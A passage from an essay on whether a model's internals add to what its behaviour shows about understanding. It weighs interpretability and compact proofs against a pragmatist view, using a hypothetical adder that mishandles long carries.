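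Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, a good description of each neuron is not enough for a certificate, because small errors in millions of descriptions could add up, as the noise does in Gross and colleagues' proofs. The descriptions might still be enough to show that a model has no general rule for carrying, or to suggest where its rule would fail.

### What internals add to behaviour

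As pragmatists, Leyton-Brown and Shoham would object that none of this adds to what the answers show. They also think that definitions of understanding based on a system's internals are too ill-defined to apply rigorously. The philosopher Robert Brandom takes a similar view of people. According to Queloz and Beckmann, he thinks that a student who wants to understand mathematics should practise until they have mastered the moves, rather than wait for an inner light to go on.

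The earlier reply still holds. A finite record of a system's answers doesn't settle how it will answer the next question, and its internals are evidence about how it will. Compact proofs also weaken the complaint about rigour, because they let us judge an account of a system's internals by the accuracy it guarantees.

The pragmatist is right that an account of the internals ultimately has to be checked against behaviour, and the two kinds of evidence work best together. For example, random sums would probably not reveal the fault in the system that looks only six columns back for a carry. A researcher who traced its carry circuit might notice that the circuit never reads beyond the sixth column, but could be mistaken, as with the dead salmon. They could settle the question by asking the system for 9,999,999 + 1.
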